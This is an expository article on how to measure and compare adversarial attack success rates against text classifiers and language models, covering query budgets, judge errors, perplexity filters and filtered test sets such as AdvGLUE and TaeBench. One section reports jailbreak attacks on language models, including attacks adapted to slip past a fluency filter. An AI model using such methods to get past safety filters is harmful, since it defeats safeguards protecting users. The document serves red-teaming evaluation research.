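Success rates can't always be matched, because some attacks can't reach the chosen level. The researchers could not tune TextFooler to push a second classifier's accuracy below 80%, so it has no results for that classifier in the lower two accuracy ranges. They also chose modest success rates so that human judges could make sense of the texts. An accuracy of 75% corresponds to a success rate of only about 22% on the LSTM, and the attacks could rank differently at the success rates above 80% that many attack papers report.

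### Equal budgets

An attack with more attempts has more chances to find an example that passes. In a test where attackers could not see inside the target translation system, TransFool succeeded on 70.19% of English-to-French sentences with an average of 27 queries per sentence. WSLS, a word-replacement attack, succeeded on 56.21% with an average of 1,423. Because TransFool used fewer queries, extra attempts cannot explain its higher success rate. If WSLS had succeeded more often, its higher rate might have come from the extra queries rather than a better method.

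Even query counts can leave out some of an attack's computation. TransFool worked out its changes on a second translation system, to which it had full access, before querying the target. Sadrizadeh and colleagues also report running times of about 43 seconds for TransFool and 1,905 seconds for WSLS on the same hardware. The simplest fair test is to give every attack the same maximum number of queries, count an input as a failure if the queries run out, and plot the filtered success rate against that maximum.

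The victim model must also receive the same instructions in each attack being compared. Against the smaller Llama 2 model, PromptAttack's success on one inference dataset ranged from 51% to 94% depending on how the researchers described the task to the model. This range is wider than most differences between attacks that such papers report.

### When two rates are comparable

Chouldechova and colleagues give two conditions that together are enough for a meaningful comparison of attack success rates in red teaming, the practice of attacking an AI system to find its weaknesses. They treat a published rate as an estimate of an underlying quantity, just as the survival rate in a drug trial estimates the rate for all future patients. The first condition, "conceptual coherence", requires that the underlying quantities be worth comparing. The second, "measurement validity", requires that the published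 rates measure those quantities accurately.

Their example of a trial that fails the first condition compares three-year survival under the usual treatment with two-year survival under a new one. The new drug could look better only because its patients had less time to die. Enrolling more patients would make both numbers more precise but wouldn't make the comparison fairer. Success rates computed with different filters have the same problem, because the filter is part of the definition of success, and a confidence interval around each rate doesn't fix it.

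The number of tries is also part of the definition, because two attacks with the same one-try rate can differ greatly over ten tries. An attack with an independent 10% chance on each try at every request succeeds at least once on about 65% of requests, while the rate for an attack that always works on a tenth of requests and never on the rest stays at 10%. In a test of 100 harmful requests, Chouldechova and colleagues found that changing the randomness of the victim model's answers barely affected the average one-try rate, except at the highest settings, but greatly changed how the chance of success varied between requests.

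The second condition can fail even if everyone uses the same definition, because judges make mistakes. Boreiko and colleagues compared several automatic judges with human labels on 2,000 model responses to jailbreaking attacks. One judge missed 18% of the successful attacks and wrongly counted 4% of the unsuccessful ones. Another missed 42% and wrongly counted 3%. If the true success rate were 50%, the measured rate would be 43% with the first judge and about 31% with the second, so two papers that used different judges could publish rates 12 points apart for the same responses.

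### One filter for every attack

Boreiko and colleagues also tried to put five jailbreaking attacks on an equal footing. They gave all of them the same fluency filter and measured the computation each one needed. The filter uses counts of neighbouring token pairs in a trillion tokens of ordinary text and code. It estimates the probability of a token from how often it follows the one before it:

P(token | previous token) = (count of the pair) ÷ (count of the previous token)

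To avoid zero probabilities, the researchers add one to the count of each pair. They then compute the perplexity of every run of eight tokens in the input, and the filter rejects the input if any run's perplexity exceeds 38,276. They chose this cut-off so that 99.9% of ordinary text would pass. Many earlier filters use the victim model's own perplexity, so the filter differs for each victim, whereas pair counts give a text the same score whichever model it targets.

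The table shows average success rates across ten victim models. For the last column, the researchers adapted each attack to search for texts that would pass the filter.

| Attack | No filter | Filtered afterwards | Adapted to the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRS | 89% | About 0% | 82% |
| GCG | 28% | About 0% | 24% |
| AutoDAN | 22% | Limited effect | 19% |
| PAIR | 13% | Limited effect | 13% |
| BEAST | 10% | Limited effect | 10% |

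Filtering the finished examples would have moved the two strongest attacks to the bottom of the ranking, but they returned to the top once every attack could take the filter into account. A success rate computed after such filtering is a lower bound on the attack's true rate, and the gap may be much larger for one attack than for another. These rates can therefore be used to rank sets of finished examples, but they are unreliable for ranking the methods that produced them.

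Even when every attack is tested with the same cut-off, the choice of cut-off affects the success rate. In a smaller test on one Llama 2 model, PRS succeeded 90% of the time without a filter and 62% with the standard cut-off. With a stricter cut-off that 95% of ordinary text would pass, it struggled to exceed 25%. A developer who published only the last figure could make the model look fairly safe, but the stricter cut-off would also reject far more harmless text.

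A shared filter can also treat texts unequally. In a test of 300 translated requests, the filter rejected 0.3% of them in English, 29% in German and 69% in Finnish, but none in Chinese or Korean. It would be unsuitable for comparing an attack in English with one in Finnish.

Measuring computation was also useful. When the researchers replaced their filter with one based on the victim's own perplexity, PRS reached the same 62% success rate but needed about 4.5 times as much computation. Under a tight compute budget, the attack might have stopped before it succeeded, and the model would have looked more robust only because the filter was slow to evaluate.

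### What to report

A paper that gives a filtered success rate should include:

- the four counts behind it: inputs tested, inputs answered correctly, raw successes and successes that pass the filter
- the raw and filtered rates, both with correctly answered inputs as the denominator
- the filter's exact question or formula, its cut-off, the version of any model it uses, and any attacks exempt from part of it
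- whether the filter ran during the search, afterwards or both
- the share of unaltered originals that the filter rejects
- the limits on queries, tries and computation, and the rule for choosing among several successful tries
- the victim model's version, settings and task instructions
- the sample size and confidence interval, if people judged only some of the examples
- every original and altered text with its score or verdict, where it is safe to publish them, so that others can apply a different cut-off.

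## Building a filtered test set

Researchers can also publish the examples that pass a filter, so that others can test new models without running the attacks again. AdvGLUE (2021) relies on people for its final check. TaeBench (2025) is about 50 times as large and relies mainly on trained models, with people checking samples. The papers on both sets give figures for each stage of filtering, so readers can work out how many examples each stage removed.

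### How the AdvGLUE team filtered

Wang and colleagues started from GLUE, a standard collection of English-language tasks, and altered items from five of them: SST-2 (short film reviews), QQP (spotting duplicate questions from the website Quora) and the inference tasks MNLI, RTE and QNLI. Most of the examples went through four stages:

1. Eight attacks altered the texts to fool one of three victim models: BERT, RoBERTa and an ensemble of RoBERTa models.
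2. The researchers kept an example only if it transferred, meaning that it also fooled the other two models.
3. They discarded word-level examples with more than 15% of the words changed. For sentence-level attacks, they kept the examples with the highest BERTScores.
4. Five people labelled each remaining example. It stayed only if at least four of them agreed on a label and that label was the original one.

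The judges first practised on 20 unaltered items, and only those who got at least 85% right could continue. On MNLI, 33 of 100 workers qualified. The filter did not screen for natural-looking text, so typos and odd grammar stayed in the set as long as people agreed on the label.

Wang and colleagues then added 1,760 examples that skipped these filtering stages, about a third of the 4,978 items in the AdvGLUE test set. Some append distracting text, such as a random web address, and others come from earlier collections of hand-written tests. The researchers considered these examples valid by definition or already checked by people.

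At least one doubtful example also passed the vote. A QQP item originally paired a question about learning mixed martial arts (MMA) at 26 with one about learning it at 24, and the correct label was "not equivalent". The attack changed the first question to "You can learn MMA at 24?" The two questions now mean much the same thing, but the paper presents the victim models' answer of "equivalent" as a mistake.

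### Raw and filtered rates on MNLI

The table shows each attack's success rate on MNLI before and after filtering, averaged over the three victim models. T3 and SCPN use a sentence's grammatical structure to rewrite it, and AdvFever applies fixed templates. SememePSO takes substitute words from a database of word meanings, and CompAttack combines several kinds of word change.

| Attack | Raw success | Success after filtering | Filter rate |
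|---|---|---|---|
| T3 | 91.23% | 3.41% | 96.27% |
| SCPN | 87.73% | 6.75% | 92.31% |
| SememePSO | 78.45% | 3.48% | 95.59% |
| TextBugger | 69.35% | 8.94% | 87.12% |
| CompAttack | 68.58% | 3.11% | 95.45% |
| BERT-Attack | 65.02% | 2.58% | 96.10% |
| TextFooler | 61.50% | 1.55% | 97.55% |
| AdvFever | 2.25% | 0.30% | 86.63% |

T3 fell from first place to fourth, swapping places with TextBugger. The other six attacks kept their ranks, including TextFooler in seventh.

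TextBugger probably did well because people can understand its text despite the typos. Judges rejected about 35% of the TextBugger examples that reached them on MNLI, compared with 77% to 83% for the other four word-level attacks. In Wang and colleagues' figures, TextBugger has the highest filtered success rate on only three of the five tasks, although they say it has the highest rate across tasks. T3 had a higher rate on SST-2 (10.45% against 8.85%) and on QNLI (7.59% against 5.87%).

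These filtered rates are lower than the rates after a validity check alone. If an attack finds a valid example that fools BERT but not RoBERTa, the transfer stage discards it and the attack on BERT counts as a failure. Leaving out the transfer stage gives a better measure of how often an attack succeeds against one model.

### What the 90% figure means

The AdvGLUE paper's abstract states that around 90% of the attacks' examples either change the original meaning or mislead human annotators. Other researchers have repeated this claim, including Cao, Sun and colleagues (2025) in *Human-in-the-Loop Generation of Adversarial Texts*. However, people never saw most of the discarded examples, so the figure does not mean that people looked at the attacks' examples and found 90% of them invalid.

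An appendix to the AdvGLUE paper breaks down the losses for the five word-level attacks. The last column is calculated from the others, which give percentages of raw successes, averaged over the attacks.

| Task | Did not transfer | Too many words changed | Rejected by people | Kept | Share of judged examples that people rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 61.5 | 16.0 | 12.0 | 10.4 | 53% |
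| MNLI | 41.4 | 39.4 | 13.6 | 5.6 | 71% |
| RTE | 56.0 | 21.4 | 13.1 | 9.5 | 58% |
| QNLI | 63.6 | 18.6 | 12.5 | 5.4 | 70% |
| QQP | 50.7 | 34.0 | 10.3 | 5.0 | 68% |

On SST-2, the filter removed 89.6% of the examples, but human judgement accounts for only 12.0 points of this. The transfer stage accounts for 61.5 points, and an example can be valid even if it fails to fool a second or third model. The limit on changed words accounts for another 16.0 points and can also reject a text whose label is still correct.

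People rejected about half of the SST-2 examples they saw and roughly 60% to 70% of those for the other tasks. If the examples they never saw were of the same quality, between 29% and 47% of raw successes would have passed the vote, depending on the task. That is several times the share that AdvGLUE kept.

This estimate could be too high or too low. The examples with many changed words were probably worse than those that people judged. But the transfer stage may have made the judged examples worse than average, because invalid examples tend to transfer well. Suppose an attack produces 500 valid examples and 500 whose correct label has reversed. Other models might make the same mistake on 30% of the valid ones, which leaves 150. On the reversed ones, a good model will usually give the new correct answer, which the researchers count as wrong. If it does so 90% of the time, 450 remain. The transfer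 stage has then raised the invalid share from 50% to 75%, which is a good reason to have people check the examples after that stage rather than before.

Some of the rejections also reflect ordinary disagreement about the tasks. Wang and colleagues had their qualified judges label 100 unaltered items per task, and the majority vote matched the official label on 95% of SST-2 items but only 85% of MNLI items. An item whose majority vote is wrong can't pass the four-vote rule, so the rule would have rejected at least 15% of the unaltered MNLI items. It rejected far more of the altered ones, 71%, so the attacks did make the labels less certain.

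### Human scores on a set that people filtered

The four-vote rule also inflates the human scores for the finished set. It removes every text on which the judges were badly split, so agreement was almost certain to rise. On MNLI, Fleiss' kappa rose from 0.33 before filtering to 0.67 afterwards.

Wang and colleagues estimated human accuracy by comparing one of the five filtering judges, chosen at random, with the majority vote of all five. At least four of the five agreed on every example that passed, so the expected score can't fall below 80%. The 89% they report for MNLI therefore doesn't show how well a new reader would do. To compare people with models fairly, researchers need judges who took no part in the filtering.

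### How the TaeBench team filtered

In *TaeBench*, Zhu, Bespalov and colleagues (2025) built a much larger set to test toxic-comment detectors. They used 25 variants of published attacks to alter toxic Wikipedia comments and tweets until one of three small detectors, based on BERT or its compact version, DistilBERT, labelled them harmless. This produced 936,742 examples.

Many of the adversarial examples were no longer toxic. In one, the "incompetent idiots" running Seattle became "capable geeks". The researchers filtered the examples in four steps and had people judge a random sample of 200 after each step.

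| After this step | Examples left | Judged toxic | Judged natural |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filtering | 936,742 | 88.53% | 79.63% |
| Removing exact duplicates | 475,248 | 88.78% | 81.63% |
| Checking grammar with LanguageTool | 425,048 | 88.71% | 80.90% |
| Scoring naturalness with a classifier | 401,782 | 87.97% | 85.25% |
| Checking toxicity with two models | 264,672 | 94.17% | 85.99% |

Almost half of the raw examples were duplicates. Left in, they would have given some texts extra weight in every score.

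The grammar check removed another 50,200 examples without improving either measure. This isn't surprising, since the judges were told to accept informal "internet language" as natural, and a grammar checker is likely to flag it. The naturalness classifier removed only 23,266 examples, yet raised the share judged natural by more than four points. The researchers had trained it on 2,370 altered texts labelled by people, which were the kind of text it would have to classify.

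With 200 texts per sample, the improvements are uncertain. The toxic share rose from 88.53% to 94.17%, only slightly more than chance would easily explain. The rise in naturalness could be due to chance.

### Toxic examples that the filter lost

The same figures give a rough estimate of false rejections. If 88.78% of the 475,248 unique examples were toxic, about 422,000 were toxic, while TaeBench contains about 249,000 toxic examples (94.17% of 264,672). The three steps after deduplication therefore removed about 173,000 toxic examples, or 41%. Sampling error alone could move this percentage by about four points either way.

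Some of these examples were toxic but unnatural, so by the researchers' own standard the filter was right to remove them. That doesn't explain the toxic examples removed in the last step, which checks only toxicity. That step removed 137,110 examples, and by the same calculation about 104,000 of them, or three quarters, were toxic. It also removed about two thirds of the non-toxic examples that had reached it.

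One cause is that an example stayed only if both Mistral 7B, a small language model, and a RoBERTa classifier trained on human labels classified it as toxic. Mistral's accuracy was 76%, and the classifier detected about 93% of toxic texts in a separate test. If Mistral also detected 76% of toxic texts and the two models' mistakes were independent, both would detect 71% of them. The step would then lose the other 29%, which is almost exactly the loss estimated from the samples.

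The models and the human judges also used different definitions of toxicity. Mistral was prompted to judge whether a text contained "rude, disrespectful or unreasonable language". The human judges had a broader definition that included sexual content and propaganda, and their instructions gave a polite request for sex tips as an example of a toxic text. Mistral could follow its prompt correctly and still reject such a text.

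Requiring two models to recognise the toxicity also tends to remove the texts that detectors are most likely to miss, which are the most useful ones for a test. This may explain why OpenAI's moderation service missed 24.10% of the unaltered toxic Wikipedia comments but only 21.68% of the altered ones in TaeBench. The unaltered comments had not been filtered, and filtering them too would make the comparison fairer.

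### A test set with only one correct answer

Every text in TaeBench is supposed to be toxic, so a detector that flags everything would get a perfect score. Zhu and colleagues therefore also altered harmless texts until a detector flagged them, filtered the results, and added them to a second version, TaeBench+. The table shows how four detectors performed on the Wikipedia comments.

| Detector | Altered toxic texts missed | Altered harmless texts flagged |
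|---|---|---|
| NeMo Guardrails | 8.94% | 60.30% |
| OpenAI moderation | 21.68% | 33.40% |
| Detoxify | 36.20% | 81.27% |
| Llama Guard | 77.22% | 3.49% |

NeMo Guardrails looks best and Llama Guard worst on the toxic texts, but Llama Guard rarely flagged the harmless ones. Llama Guard missed 77.22% of the altered toxic comments, but it had already missed 43.83% of the unaltered ones, so the attacks account for less than half of the higher rate. A filtered test set should include texts with every label the model can give, and researchers should publish scores on the unaltered originals alongside it.

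### Keeping only the hard examples

AdvGLUE's transfer stage deliberately makes the test harder by keeping only texts that fooled BERT and RoBERTa models, so similar models are almost guaranteed to do badly on it. A larger version of BERT scored below random guessing on all five tasks. This doesn't show that an attacker could push BERT below chance with ordinary valid examples, because the researchers had removed the attempts that BERT withstood.

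Selection can also distort comparisons between models. Suppose two new models each get 20% of all valid adversarial texts wrong. One makes much the same mistakes as BERT and fails on 80% of the selected texts, while the other makes different mistakes and fails on 20% of them. The first would score 20% and the second 80%, even though they are equally robust overall.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge the concern that a model could top the ranking just by making different errors from the three victim models. They reply that ELECTRA, which was trained differently, averaged 41.69% on AdvGLUE, below RoBERTa's 50.21%, although it had beaten RoBERTa on ordinary GLUE. This is good evidence that the examples exploit weaknesses beyond those of BERT and RoBERTa, but it doesn't show that the set ranks every model fairly. Choosing victim models from several families would reduce the problem, and so would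 publishing a second score for valid examples that fooled only one model.

### How recent models score

In *aiXamine*, Deniz, Boshmaf and colleagues (2026) ran AdvGLUE on a range of recent models. Their main tables list "GPT-5", "Claude-4.5" and "Gemini 3", but an appendix shows that these were smaller versions (GPT-5 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and a preview of Gemini 3 Flash). The table gives the percentage of correct answers, with results for two older models from Wang and colleagues for comparison.

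| Model | MNLI | QNLI | QQP | RTE | SST-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT large | 28.7 | 39.8 | 37.9 | 40.5 | 33.0 |
| DeBERTa large | 58.4 | 57.9 | 60.4 | 78.9 | 57.9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 53.7 | 82.4 | 67.9 | 88.9 | 67.6 |
| GPT-5 mini | 73.6 | 80.4 | 79.5 | 90.1 | 72.3 |
| Grok 4 Fast | 65.3 | 79.7 | 80.8 | 96.3 | 79.1 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 79.3 | 85.8 | 84.6 | 87.7 | 79.1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 86.8 | 81.8 | 83.3 | 90.1 | 85.1 |

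The newer models do much better on most tasks, but they still make many errors. On MNLI, Claude Haiku 4.5 even scored below DeBERTa, one of the best models of 2021.

The old and new scores are only roughly comparable. Wang and colleagues trained their models on each task and tested them on a hidden set of 4,978 items. Deniz and colleagues used 576 items, which matches the public development set without one of the two parts of MNLI. That leaves 78 to 148 items per task, so many of the scores could be off by six to ten points by chance. The development set has also been online since 2021, and some models may have been trained on it.

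Deniz and colleagues don't report scores on the unaltered texts, so it is also unclear how many of the errors the attacks caused. At one point they describe AdvGLUE as "clean conditions", but its texts are adversarial. A model that gets 54% on the altered MNLI items might also disagree with many of the official labels on the originals, as the human judges sometimes did. On the RTE part of AdvGLUE++, which nobody filtered in this way, every model in their detailed results scored between 41% and 58%, which is close to chance and is what one would expect if many of the labels were wrong.

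### Updating an old test set

A fixed test set gradually becomes less informative about new models, because its examples exploit the weaknesses of old ones. Cao and colleagues therefore propose repeating the whole process whenever a new model, dataset or attack appears. They built a program for this and used it to make AdvTS, a test set in Tibetan script.

One filtered test set came from attacks on a Tibetan version of BERT on two tasks, classifying news titles and judging sentiment. An automatic filter removed texts whose edit distance from the original (the number of characters inserted, deleted or replaced) was more than 10% of the text's length. Three people then compared each remaining text with its original and rated how acceptable it was from 1 to 5. An example stayed only if all three gave it a 4 or 5.

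The question suits attacks that swap similar-looking syllables, because the judges consider both appearance and meaning. But it doesn't cover whether the label still applies, so the filter can reject a text that has visibly changed but still belongs to the same class. Cao and colleagues tested three sizes of CINO, a newer model that covers Tibetan, and all three scored between 55.7% and 57.3%. They don't give scores on the original texts alongside these, so the low scores may partly reflect how hard the tasks are.

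Updating the test set also makes scores harder to compare, because a higher score may mean a better model or an easier test. Researchers can avoid this confusion by numbering each version, keeping the old ones available, and running a few of the same models on the old and new versions.

### Filtered examples as training data

Researchers also add adversarial examples to a model's training data to make it more robust, which is called adversarial training. Filtering ought to help by removing examples with wrong labels, but so far the measured benefit is small.

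Zhu and colleagues trained one DistilBERT detector on ordinary Wikipedia comments and others on those comments plus adversarial examples. The filtered and unfiltered sets of adversarial examples were the same size. The F1 score in the last column balances missed toxic comments against false alarms.

| Added examples | Altered toxic texts missed | Altered harmless texts flagged | F1 on ordinary comments |
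|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.99% | 56.38% | 81.38% |
| Unfiltered | 16.55% | 76.31% | 79.24% |
| Filtered (TaeBench) | 14.58% | 75.05% | 80.41% |
| Filtered, with harmless texts added in balance | 16.29% | 53.02% | 82.04% |

Adding unfiltered examples cut the share of missed texts by 58 percentage points, and filtering them cut it by only two more. With a second detector, Detoxify, filtering slightly raised the share missed, from 22.92% to 23.25%. The test should have favoured the filtered examples, because its texts had passed the same filter. The difference may be small partly because about 89% of the unfiltered examples were toxic, so there were few wrong labels to remove.

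In 2020, Morris and colleagues compared TextFooler with their stricter version of it. From 9,595 film reviews, TextFooler produced 7,382 training examples and the stricter attack produced 825. They added each set to the original reviews, trained BERT five times on each combined set, and attacked the resulting models. Neither set changed robustness significantly. TextFooler's examples lowered accuracy on ordinary reviews, while the stricter ones raised it slightly. The comparison can't isolate the effect of quality because TextFooler's set was about nine times as large. The stricter examples also came from limits applied during the search rather than from filtering afterward.

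The two studies measured different things, which is why they seem to disagree about whether adversarial training works at all. Morris and colleagues ran new attacks on the retrained models, so the attacks could search for remaining weaknesses. Zhu and colleagues used a fixed set of texts from the same 25 attack variants that had supplied the training examples. Their detectors clearly learned to recognise those kinds of changes, but an attacker who searched again might still get through. Morris and colleagues also found that robustness varied a lot between training runs, so a two-point gap between filtered and unfiltered examples could easily come from a single lucky run.

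In the DistilBERT results, the mix of labels mattered more than the filter. Training only on altered toxic texts raised the share of altered harmless texts that the detector flagged from 56% to about 75%, whether or not the researchers had filtered the examples. Balancing these with harmless examples lowered the share to 53%, but the detector then missed slightly more toxic texts than it did with TaeBench alone.
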